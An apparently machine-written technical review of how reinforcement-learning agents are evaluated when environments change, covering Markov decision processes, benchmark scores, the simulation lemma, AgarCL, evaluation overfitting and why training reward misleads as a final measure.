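# Evaluating reinforcement-learning agents in changing environments

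## Reinforcement learning, benchmark scores and changing environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts on an environment. After each action it receives an observation and a number, called the reward, and over many trials it becomes more likely to choose actions that bring more reward. The method has produced programs that beat world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines used in fusion research. Developers now also train language-model agents this way, including some that work by typing commands into a computer.

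Researchers usually report a reinforcement-learning agent's performance as a single score, its average result on a fixed set of tasks. The score is a reliable guide to later performance as long as the tasks, rules, goals and other participants stay the same as in the test, but outside the laboratory these often change.

### Agents, policies and returns

For a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, the state at any moment consists of its position, its battery charge and the patches of floor that are still dirty. Its actions are to drive forward, turn and return to the charging dock. The designer might give it a reward of +1 for every patch it cleans and −10 for running out of charge. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. One part of the policy might be "below 15 per cent charge, return to the dock". In modern systems the policy is usually a neural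 network, and learning consists of adjusting the network's numerical parameters.

The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function p(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking that action there. "Markov" means that these quantities depend only on the present state and action, whatever route the agent took to get there. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, which from time t onwards is

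G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts about a third as much.

One outing of the vacuum cleaner, from dock to dock, is an episode. When it ends, the next one starts afresh. For continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as keeping a flat clean all year round, researchers often measure the average reward per step instead.

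A finite Markov decision process always has at least one fixed policy that is at least as good as every other, so an agent that has found one has nothing left to learn. This mathematical fact has shaped how researchers test reinforcement-learning agents.

### How a benchmark score is made

The usual procedure follows from that. Researchers train the agent, then freeze its policy so that it no longer learns, then run the frozen policy for a number of episodes and record the return of each. They repeat the whole exercise with several random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and a different one gives a different initial network and different luck in exploration, so that two runs of the same algorithm can end far apart. With M seeds and N test episodes per seed, the score is

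score = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n G^(m,n)

where G^(m,n) is the return in the n-th test episode of the m-th trained policy. A benchmark with many tasks adds one more average, over tasks. For language-model agents the return is often just 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, and the average becomes a pass rate.

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this way of working "train-then-fix". It traces the practice from TD-Gammon, the backgammon program of the 1990s, through AlphaGo and the Dota 2 system OpenAI Five, all of which trained extensively and then competed with fixed policies. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) had already remarked that this habit is odd. A program that learns from examples labelled by people needs a separate training phase because the labels run out. Researchers test agents that receive rewards as they act in the same way, although these agents don't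 need a separate phase.

The score rests on several assumptions that are not visible in the number. It assumes that the transition and reward functions stay as they were in training, and that the tester can reset the environment to start each episode from the same kind of state. It also assumes that learning happens in a separate phase, so anything the agent learns during the test does not count, and that the list of tasks is set in advance. All of these assumptions hold by construction in a simulator. Behdin and colleagues point out that stationarity and resets are rare in actual use, because nobody can return a flat, a market or a customer to an earlier state. They therefore prefer a model in which the environment responds to the agent's entire history, which never repeats.

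Freezing a policy fixes its parameters but not always its behaviour. A language model with frozen parameters can still act differently as its context, the record of recent events that it takes as input, fills up with the results of earlier actions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through their input alone.

### Closed and open worlds

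In a closed-world evaluation, the tasks and rules are fully specified beforehand and then held constant. Testing a chess program over a thousand games under the ordinary rules is an example. In an open-world evaluation, at least some of the tasks, rules or participants are not fixed in advance.

Two groups of researchers use the term "open-world" to mean rather different things. The older usage concerns unannounced novelties. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on these called SAIL-ON. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, reports that the programme defined a novelty as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in the agent's model of the outside world, including other agents. The board game Monopoly was one of the programme's test beds. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes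 an agent that had to work out hidden changes to the game from the dice rolls it saw, and cope with them. For example, a die might be added or removed, or the dice might have extra sides or a different chance of each number.

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, keep the strategies fixed and change the game. They ran tournaments between 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray, before and after 20 changes to the payoffs. They did the same for 10 poker strategies under 5 rule changes. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, apply a similar test to language-model agents. They keep an agent's instructions and the pass criterion the same but alter the computer it works on without telling it, for example by making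 a directory read-only. On one of their three test sets, the average pass rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. They kept only alterations that broke a solution known to work, so the drop measures how badly agents cope when a change disrupts their strategy, not how often that happens in ordinary use.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newer, narrower usage, which reserves "open-world evaluation" for close study of a few long, messy, real tasks.

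### Where change comes from

Non-stationarity is change over time in an environment's dynamics, rewards, observations, available actions, tasks or other participants. Behdin and colleagues identify four origins of the changes that a deployed agent encounters.

The agent's own actions are one source of change in its environment. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting a certain kind of content changes what its users like, so their tastes next month no longer match the data it learned from. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, each match between a driver and a passenger moves a car across town and changes which matches are possible afterwards.

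Dynamics also change for reasons outside the agent's control. Seasons change, hardware ages and markets shift. The vacuum cleaner's brushes wear down, or somebody lays a carpet. Some of these changes are periodic, so an agent could learn to expect them, while others are random.

Goals can also change. The owner of the vacuum cleaner may decide that quiet after nine in the evening matters more than dust. The old policy is then wrong, even though the floor, battery and motors behave as before. In commercial systems, the cause might be a new regulation or a tighter safety constraint. People impose these changes, and the agent can't detect them unless someone updates the reward signal to match.

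The remaining source is situations that the agent never met in training. The code-completion tool Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day across many kinds of codebases, and it keeps encountering patterns that were missing from its training data. Behdin and colleagues single out rare events with very large negative rewards as dangerous, since an agent that has never seen such an event may treat it as impossible. Unlike the others, this source can arise even when the world has not changed. Broader training and testing can in principle cover more of these situations, but data collected today cannot include next year's regulations.

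Real deployments combine these sources. Behdin and colleagues rate the agent's own actions as the main difficulty at Lyft, with shifting demand and one-off events such as concerts adding to it. For robots that learned in simulation, they rank dynamics first, because the real machine's friction, mass and sensor delays never quite match the simulator's. The list has no separate heading for other participants, although a rival who learns from every game changes the consequences of an action, just as a worn brush does.

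An evaluator also needs to know how the environment changes over time. An abrupt change replaces the rules from one step to the next, and earlier experience can immediately become harmful. Under gradual drift, old experience loses its value slowly, and the agent has to keep adapting without reacting to noise. Recurring change brings back old conditions, such as winter, so an agent benefits from retaining what it learned. Run and Ding add periodic change, a widening range of tasks, and changes that an adversary times to do the most damage.

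Run and Ding note that an agent that relies only on recent experience can excel under one-way drift, while an agent that keeps everything can excel when old conditions recur. Neither result shows that the agent can tell which of its memories still apply. Run and Ding suggest labelling every test by what changes, how it changes and how visible the change is to the agent. Under this scheme, a sudden switch of reward that the agent can detect only from its results would be "reward/abrupt/partial". Visibility matters because if a message announces each switch, an agent can pass by reading the message, and the test gives little evidence of whether it would have detected the switch on its own.

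Average return is an imprecise measure in changing environments. Two agents can have the same average even if one recovers immediately after each change and the other collapses, then does very well while the environment is stable. For this reason, some researchers prefer dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to a comparator that always follows the best policy for the current environment.

### Problems in which learning never ends

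If the rules keep changing, there may be no fixed optimal policy to justify freezing the agent. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a problem as one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning.

It is difficult to define what it means for an agent to stop learning. Abel and colleagues treat an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and choose a reference set of simple behaviours, called the basis and written Λ_B. For a neural network, the basis could be all the policies that a network of that size can represent, one for each setting of its parameters. Learning then means switching between members of the basis as experience comes in. An agent "reaches" the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like the same member forever. An agent that never reaches the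 basis is a continual learner. The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if no agent that maximises v(λ, e) over Λ ever reaches Λ_B, where Λ is the set of agents available to the designer and v(λ, e) is the performance of agent λ in environment e.

Abel and colleagues use a grid world that contains ten different Markov decision processes. At each step, there is a 0.001 probability that the active process switches to another, so switches happen about every thousand steps on average. The agent sees its position on the grid but not which process is active, and each process has a different best policy. Abel and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. One version updated its estimates by a constant fraction, 0.1, with each new experience. The other shrank that fraction towards zero, which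 is necessary for the estimates to settle. Averaged over 250 runs, the version with the constant fraction earned more reward. Abel and colleagues call the conclusion "unsurprising", and it is, but the version that earned less is the one recommended in the theory of fixed environments.

Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the choice of basis, which is an obvious objection to the definition. If the basis already contains an agent that detects each switch and changes its policy to suit, that agent is a single fixed member of the basis. It then counts as having stopped learning, and the same grid world is no longer a continual problem. Abel and colleagues prove that this can be done in nearly every case. They reply that any definition of learning needs some reference point, and that in practice memory, computing power and the choice of network leave the designer little freedom. The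 reply seems fair, but it means that a test can be called continual only for a particular kind of agent in a particular environment. Whether a language model that adapts through its context counts as learning also depends on the choice of basis.

### Fixed worlds that appear to change

An environment whose rules never change can still look non-stationary to an agent that sees only part of it. Khetarpal and colleagues distinguish this description of change from one in which parts of the environment really do vary with time, and they regard the two as complementary views of the same problem. For example, if someone shuts the kitchen door every weekday morning, the floor plan seems to change without warning to a robot vacuum cleaner, unless it has a calendar and can predict the change from one fixed rule.

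Koop measured the effect in a very small world of twenty places, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. The agent moves at random between neighbouring places. On some steps it looks at the colour around it, and its task is to predict that colour before looking. Its only memory is a single adjustable number. The best fixed prediction is the long-run average, a 50 per cent chance of black, which gives an average error of 0.69 (measured as cross-entropy, where lower is better). An agent that keeps moving its prediction towards the last colour it saw does far better, because after seeing black it is probably still in the black region. Its error was 0.10 when it looked on 80 per cent of steps and 0.45 when it looked on 20 per cent. With very large adjustments, however, it did worse than the fixed prediction. Only the agent's position changes in this world, so an agent that could see its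 position and remember the colour of all twenty places would have no reason to keep adjusting.

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) reports the same effect in a real game, computer Go, and Koop's thesis gives the details for a five-by-five board. One program learned a single way of valuing positions over many games. The other learned from scratch during each game, by simulating games from the current position. The second program won most of the games and spent less time learning overall. A program too small to store every position has to generalise, for example by favouring a stone in the centre, which is usually a good move. The program that relearned could discover that the corner was better in the current game.

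In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent cannot store the best policy for every situation it may meet, so it should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They argue that more computing power will not solve this problem, because the world grows more complex as computing power spreads.

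*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as larger models have to solve more tasks, fewer functions can solve them all, and training may converge on the one that underlies reality. An agent with that function would work in the real world without further learning. Which hypothesis holds depends on whether a model can grow faster than the variety of situations it has to handle, and neither comes with a measurement that settles this.

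*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tries to give the hypothesis a firmer basis by placing the agent inside the world. If the environment runs the agent's computation, as the physical world does, the agent occupies a finite part of the environment and is always smaller than it, however large the agent becomes. In this setting, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. That conclusion depends on the agent's goal, a quantity called interactivity, which measures how well an agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. This goal more or less requires continual learning by design, so the result does not automatically carry over to an agent with a different goal, such as keeping a floor clean.

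The hypothesis covers many problems, but clearly not all of them. Behdin and colleagues, who argue for continual learning in deployed systems, give checkers as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues solved the game in 2007, and further learning would not improve their program's win rate.

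## What a fixed-benchmark score certifies and how it goes out of date

A benchmark score estimates one policy's expected return in one environment. Running more test episodes makes the estimate more precise, but only for that environment. A million extra runs on a simulated bare floor would not show how well a robot vacuum cleaner works on carpet. Anyone who relies on the score later needs to know how much the return can change when the environment changes.

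### How far the return can move

The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on how far a policy's score can move when the environment changes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh, who published it in 2002. Researchers usually use the lemma to limit the prediction error of agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. But it compares one policy in any two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, so the two can also be last year's environment and this year's.

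Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Suppose also that, in any state, the expected reward changes by at most e_R and the probabilities of the next state change by at most e_P in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes over all possible next states. For example, if the chance that the vacuum cleaner gets stuck on a rug rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and its chance of rolling on falls from 99 to 98.5 per cent, the L1 distance is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01.

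Write V(s) for the expected return from state s in the old environment and V′(s) for the same policy's expected return in the new one. Each is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V′(s) = R′(s) + γ Σ P′(s′|s) V′(s′)

Subtracting one line from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P′(s′|s) V(s′), gives

V(s) − V′(s) = [R(s) − R′(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P′(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P′(s′|s) [V(s′) − V′(s′)]

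The difference in rewards is at most e_R. For the difference in probabilities, note that P and P′ both sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. If the constant is the midpoint of the possible returns, 1/(2(1−γ)), no value is further than that from zero, and the whole term is at most γe_P/(2(1−γ)). The remaining term is the gap between the two environments one step later. If D is the largest gap in any state, this term is at most γD. Therefore

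D ≤ e_R + γe_P/(2(1−γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ e_R/(1−γ) + γe_P/(2(1−γ)²)

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the rewards stay the same and e_P is 0.01, as with the rug, the return can change by at most 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. An agent that scored 90 in the old environment might therefore score as little as 40.5 in the new one. A change of 0.01 in the rewards alone could change the return by at most 1, because it affects each step only slightly, while a changed transition can leave the agent in a bad state for the rest of the run. A lower γ, which effectively shortens the run, greatly reduces the limit. With γ = 0.9, the same e_P changes the return by at most 0.45 out of 10.

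These figures describe a worst case, and 49.5 is too pessimistic even for that. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation lets a fresh e_P of probability go astray at every step, until more than all of it has gone astray. They track how much the distributions of states in the two environments still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − e_P/2)^t, which leads to

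D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−e_R)/(1−γ(1−e_P/2))

For the same numbers, this gives about 33.1. The limit can't be lowered, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. The old environment has two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with no reward, and the agent stays forever in whichever one it starts in. In the new environment, each step in the first state carries a 0.5 per cent chance of moving the agent permanently to the second. The return from the first state falls from 100 to 66.9.

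Most changes do less damage than this. The vacuum cleaner may seldom cross the rug, or it may free itself after a few seconds, and some changes raise the return. The lemma ignores these details because it uses the largest change in any state. An evaluator can use it to see how strict a guarantee would have to be. Ruling out a move of more than one point in 100 would require establishing that e_P is no greater than about 0.0002, which means that at most roughly one transition in ten thousand goes differently. That is hard to establish for a flat. The lemma doesn't apply if the change adds new states or actions.

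Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy for the old environment falls short of the best policy for the new one by at most twice the limit. In the example this is 66 points out of 100, so a perfect score before the change guarantees only that the agent will be within 66 points of the best policy after it.

### AgarCL: policies that work for a while

A score can also mislead when the rules stay the same but the agent later reaches situations that a short test did not include. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgarCL, a research environment where this seems to happen.

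AgarCL is based on the online game Agar.io. The agent steers a round cell through a flat arena. The cell starts with a mass of 25 and gains one unit for each food pellet it eats. It can also swallow smaller cells and absorb their mass, and larger cells can swallow it. The other cells are bots that follow hand-written rules. Viruses in the arena can break a cell into pieces. The agent's reward is its change in mass. If the agent is swallowed, it starts again at 25, but the arena does not reset, and the cell that ate it keeps the mass it gained.

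A policy that suits a small cell is a poor one for a large cell, because the game changes as the agent grows. A cell's speed is 100/mass^0.439, so a cell with a mass of 1,000 moves at about a fifth of the speed of a new one. Every cell loses 0.2 per cent of its mass per second. To stay the same size, a new cell must eat one pellet every 20 seconds, while a cell of 1,000 must eat two every second. The agent's view also zooms out as it grows, which changes the scale of everything it sees. A large cell can split in two and launch one half at faster prey, but the halves are easier for others to eat.

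All of this follows fixed rules, with mass as part of the state. As Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge, AgarCL is another fixed world that appears to change because the agent sees only part of the arena. Since the rules never change, e_R and e_P are both zero, and the simulation lemma would not indicate a problem.

The standard game has eight bots and 500 pellets, which the simulator replenishes every 600 ticks, or ten seconds. Mohamed and colleagues trained three widely used algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC, on this game for 160 million frames, using settings they had tuned on a shorter game. None learned an effective policy. To get a policy good enough to freeze and test, they made the game easier, with 1,024 pellets and a refill every 120 ticks, and PPO then learned a reasonable policy. They froze it after 32 million steps and again after 48 million, and ran the frozen policies with ten random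 seeds. Both started competitively and later collapsed, so a test that stopped early would have given both a good score.

With four bots instead of eight, PPO learned a fairly stable policy of collecting pellets and avoiding opponents, and freezing it did not cause the same decline. But in an appendix to the paper's preprint, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) describe a run with four bots and 500 pellets in which the policy frozen at 32 million steps collapsed. They suspect the policy frozen at 48 million steps would also have collapsed if they had waited longer. Fewer opponents may therefore only delay the collapse in some versions of the game.

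It is tempting to conclude that the agent should simply have kept learning, but the agent that did so also got worse. Plain PPO's performance began to drop before 100 million frames. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, in which a neural network gradually becomes less able to learn. Mohamed and colleagues added three methods that counteract this to PPO, and tried them in the easier game:

- Shrink and Perturb scales down all the network's parameters every 500,000 steps and mixes in some fresh random ones.
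- ReDo looks for units that have become almost inactive, every two million steps, and resets them.
- Continual Backpropagation replaces the least useful units a few at a time throughout training.

The late drop did not appear with these methods, but none of them performed strongly. Over the last 100 steps, ReDo averaged 4,234, Continual Backpropagation 3,676 and Shrink and Perturb 2,074. Plain PPO averaged 1,707 in one version of Mohamed and colleagues' appendix and 763 in another. ReDo's standard deviation was 5,041, larger than its average, so ten runs give only weak evidence of an improvement. In the standard game, with 500 pellets, the three methods showed little sign of learning. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are probably other problems, such as exploration and connecting actions to much later rewards.

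A smaller experiment shows how much a score can depend on resets. The agent had to follow a square trail of pellets while losing mass. When the game restarted every 500 steps, PPO scored 398 and a human player scored 682. Mohamed and colleagues then removed the restarts, retuned PPO and trained it again, and it scored 0. Without restarts to return it to the trail, an agent that lost sight of the pellets struggled to find them again.

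### Fixed strategies under altered rules

In AgarCL the rules stay the same and the agent's circumstances change. Kejriwal and colleagues instead kept every strategy in their tournaments fixed and changed the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma and poker. In their original Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 6 points each and two who betray get 1 each. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 10, and the cooperator gets 0. Each pair of strategies played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or 1,000 hands of poker. A strategy's score was its share of wins or, in poker, its share of the money at the end, so two opponents' scores add up to 1.

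Across the 20 new sets of payoffs, the average scores of 27 of the 30 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies differed from their original scores at the 99 per cent confidence level. Scores varied most for the strategies that always cooperate or always betray, from about 0.35 to 0.65. They hardly changed for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

The numerical size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 left every score unchanged. Another change gave 15,200 to a player who cooperated with a betrayer and only 1,110 to the betrayer. This reversed the incentives, and cooperative strategies came out ahead. The poker changes generally had smaller effects. The largest, making players exchange hands before the showdown, moved the score in an average pairing by about 0.09.

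The 27 out of 30 reflects significant shifts, which are not necessarily declines, because opponents' scores add up to 1 and one strategy's loss is another's gain. Kejriwal and colleagues chose the 20 changes by hand, so the figure applies to that list and doesn't predict the effect of a future change. They say they have no way to forecast the effect of a new rule without running the tournament.

Their measure of robustness is a strategy's average score after the changes, which mixes skill with stability. A poker player that acted at random ranked first, but it was already strong before any change, when one of the more elaborate strategies kept only 24 per cent of the money against it. Its high rank is therefore poor evidence that random play copes well with new rules.

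Scores based on winning can also hide large changes in return. Under one set of payoffs, two players who made the same move got 60 points each, and two who made different moves got 20,000 each. Every strategy scored exactly 0.5, because both players always received the same amount and neither could beat the other. But a pair that kept making different moves would have earned over 300 times as much as a pair that kept making the same one.

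### Overfitting to the test

Even if nothing changes after the test, a score can be too high because the designer has adapted the agent to the test. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) calls this evaluation overfitting. An algorithm overfits if it does well on the test but not in the target distribution, the range of conditions the test is meant to represent.

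Reinforcement learning is especially prone to one form of overfitting, because designers usually have the test simulator on their own computers. They can try any number of learning rates and starting values, and they learn more from each trial about the environment in which they will later report a score. In the extreme case, a program for Mountain Car, a standard exercise, would have the best policy already built in and would outscore every program that has to learn. Most overfitting is less blatant, and Whiteson and colleagues think it is usually unintentional.

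They distinguish overfitting from legitimate specialisation. An algorithm for hovering helicopters doesn't need to play chess, so a designer can reasonably adapt it to the conditions helicopters meet, even if it then fails everywhere else. The designer overfits by giving up performance in those conditions for a better test result.

As a remedy, they propose drawing each test environment at random from a distribution μ over a set of environments Θ. In a helicopter competition that worked this way, the wind was different and unknown in every trial. If the designer knows the distribution, other researchers can reuse the test for years, but an algorithm may become too specialised to a distribution that only approximates real winds. Keeping the distribution secret protects against that but requires a trusted third party to run the test, which is probably practical only for one-off competitions.

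Whiteson and colleagues demonstrated the idea on versions of three standard tasks in which they randomly stretched and distorted the agent's readings. They tuned each program on 25 environments and tested it on 100 others. A program that worked out the range of its readings as it ran clearly beat one with a single range wide enough for every environment, and roughly matched one that received the correct range each time. This ability would have shown no benefit in a test with one environment, since a designer could look up the range beforehand. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they chose the distribution to favour the adaptive program, so the experiment supports the method of testing more than the program.

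Neural networks made the problem more visible. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the most common benchmarks still used the same environments for training and testing. They built CoinRun, a platform game that generates levels from random seeds. The character starts at the far left and must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. An agent trained on 100 levels solved 99.5 per cent of them, but only 66.8 per cent of new levels. With 16,000 training levels, the figures were 89.2 and 87.6 per cent, so the gap had almost closed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the experiment to more games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

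A high score on held-out levels is good evidence that an agent has done more than memorise its training levels. But CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same unchanging generator. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right can score the same as one that has learned to fetch coins. Gravity, the controls and the reward are also the same in every level. The test therefore covers new combinations of familiar elements, but no changes to the elements themselves. Adding levels doesn't fix this. The agent that trained on an unlimited supply scored almost the same on new levels as on its training levels, but it would have had no more experience of a coin on the left than the agent that trained on 100.

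### Where a fixed score is still sound

A fixed score can be enough if the rules stay the same. For a solved game such as checkers, a proof of perfect play covers every opponent, including future ones, so the program needs retesting only if the rules change.

Whiteson and colleagues observe that a score matters in its own right when the test setting exactly matches the real problem. Narrow, stable tasks come close to this. The simulation lemma helps to identify such tasks. They have short runs or ways to recover from a mistake, and their operators can check that the dynamics have barely changed. A controller for a machine in a sealed, temperature-controlled room may qualify if someone tracks the machine's wear.

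Developers run regression tests to find out whether a new version of an agent has lost an ability, and these tests work better if the environment is frozen. If the new version repeatedly fails tasks that the old version passed in the same simulator, the cause must lie in the agent. If the tasks had also changed, the developers could not tell whether the agent had become worse or the tasks had become harder.

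Controlled comparisons of algorithms depend on the same principle. Cobbe and colleagues trained a small network and a larger one on 500 CoinRun levels under the same conditions. The small network solved 70.5 per cent of new levels and the larger one solved 80.3 per cent. This is sound evidence about the effect of the network in CoinRun, but weaker evidence about which network to use in a different environment, because both scores can change there, possibly in opposite directions. Whiteson and colleagues add that comparisons in a single environment are meaningful only if designers make an honest effort to ignore what they already know about it. Comparisons and regression tests also lose their value once every agent scores near the maximum or the tasks have leaked into the training data, even if the environment hasn't changed.

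## Why training reward is not enough as a final measure

Training reward, the reward that the learning algorithm is designed to increase, can rise when the agent has become no better at its job, and it can fall or stay level while the agent improves. Its advantage is that it doesn't go out of date, as a benchmark does when the world changes and its tasks stay the same. The system logs it at every step, in whatever environment the agent is in at the time, with no extra work. For an agent that learns from its users, it may be the only figure that is always current.

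### Exploration, practice and delay

A learning agent has to try actions that it does not expect to be the best. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, it takes a random action on a fraction ε of its steps and the action with the highest estimated return on the rest. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's shortest way home runs for ten steps along the top of a staircase, ε is 0.1, and one random action in four would send it over the edge. Each of those steps carries a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall, so the robot falls on about 22 per cent of its trips home. The training log includes all these falls, even though the same policy never falls when the random actions are switched off.

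The log also lags behind the agent. A training curve usually shows an average over recent episodes, most of which came from earlier versions of the policy. In large systems, the policy can even change during an episode. When Cursor trained its coding agent Composer 2, some machines attempted tasks while others updated the network, and the parameters could change partway through an attempt, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

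Training reward can also make a policy look better than it is. In Koop's two-colour world, an agent that kept adjusting its prediction had a low error. If Koop had frozen the agent just after it saw black, it would have kept predicting black in the white region.

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) define one measure for the policy an agent has learned and another for the reward it collects while learning. They study robots that learn with almost no human help in resetting the scene between attempts. At each step t, the learning algorithm A produces an action a_t, which the robot carries out, and a policy π_t, which is the algorithm's current best guess at how to do the task. The action may be exploratory, so it need not come from π_t.

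Deployed-policy evaluation tests only the best guess. Let J_D(π) be the expected return of policy π when it starts from one of the task's ordinary starting states and chooses every action:

J_D(π) = E[ Σ_j γ^j r(s_j, a_j) ]

D(A) = Σ_t [ J_D(π*) − J_D(π_t) ]

π* is the best policy, and D(A) adds up how far each successive guess π_t falls short of it. Lower is better, so an algorithm does well by finding a good policy early. Sharma and colleagues ran π_t ten times after every 10,000 training steps and withheld the results from the learning algorithm. They left out J_D(π*) because it is the same for every algorithm as long as the environment doesn't change.

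Continuing evaluation is the average reward per step over the agent's whole life, exploration included:

C(A) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) E[ Σ_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t, a_t) ]

Higher is better, and π_t does not appear in the formula at all.

Sharma and colleagues compared algorithms on six simulated tasks, with five seeds each and a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. In one task a gripper moves a mug to a marked place, and in another a robot arm closes a door. The table gives the final policy's return in a separate test (maximum 1) and the average reward per step during training.

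| Algorithm | Mug, final policy | Mug, training | Door, final policy | Door, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.00 | 0.373 |
| Forward-backward RL | 0.94 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.329 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.369 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.574 |

On the mug task, the ordinary algorithm earned the most reward in training and produced the worst policy. On the door task, it earned about the same training reward as forward-backward RL, given standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08, but its final policy never closed the door, while forward-backward RL's always did. The difference comes from how much each algorithm practises. To practise closing a door, a robot has to open it again, which earns no reward. Forward-backward RL trains a second policy to undo the task, so it spends much of its training earning no reward, whereas the ordinary algorithm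 has an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward. Training reward and final performance don't always conflict, since VaPRL had the highest training reward on the door task and also learned a good policy.

### Tasks and opponents that change with the agent

Many developers train game-playing agents by self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. Let w(π, π′) be the probability that policy π beats policy π′, with sides drawn at random and a draw counting as half a win. One player's win is the other's loss, so

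w(π, π′) + w(π′, π) = 1

If both players use the same policy, this becomes 2w(π, π) = 1, so the win rate is one half whether the agent is a beginner or a world champion. Developers often include older versions among the opponents, which raises the win rate a little above one half, but the excess depends on how fast the agent has been improving and is a poor measure of its strength. A win rate above one half may not even indicate improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that switches from rock to paper beats its previous version every time, and does so again by switching to scissors, but after a third switch it is playing rock again.

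Training on a changing set of tasks has a similar effect. In the later stages of Composer 2's training, Cursor gave more weight to hard tasks, which it identified by signs such as the number of turns an attempt took. Suppose an agent solves 90 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, and four fifths of its tasks are easy. Its average is 76 per cent. Later it solves 95 per cent of the easy tasks and 40 per cent of the hard ones, but seven tenths of its tasks are now hard, so its average drops to 56.5 per cent even though it has improved on both kinds. Reporting each kind separately solves the problem in this example, but not in worlds such as DeepMind's XLand, which generates huge numbers of tasks whose scores can't be compared.

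### Helper terms and revised rewards

The training reward often measures more than whether the agent achieved its goal. An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task may rarely receive a reward, so designers add smaller rewards for useful steps. OpenAI, for example, rewarded OpenAI Five for progress within a game. Designers also add terms for how the agent should behave. Composer 2's reward covered coding style and communication as well as solving the task, with penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

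Cursor also penalised effort. Its penalty depends on a quantity x, a weighted total of the text, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^{1−q} − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. Its slope is (1 + kx)^{−q}, so each further unit of effort adds less to the penalty than the one before. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first unit adds about 0.8 and the 100th adds about 0.1. This gives the agent a strong incentive to be quick on easy tasks and leaves it room to work longer on hard ones. The term is useful because users want quick answers, but the total reward can rise because the agent has become briefer, while it solves no more tasks than before.

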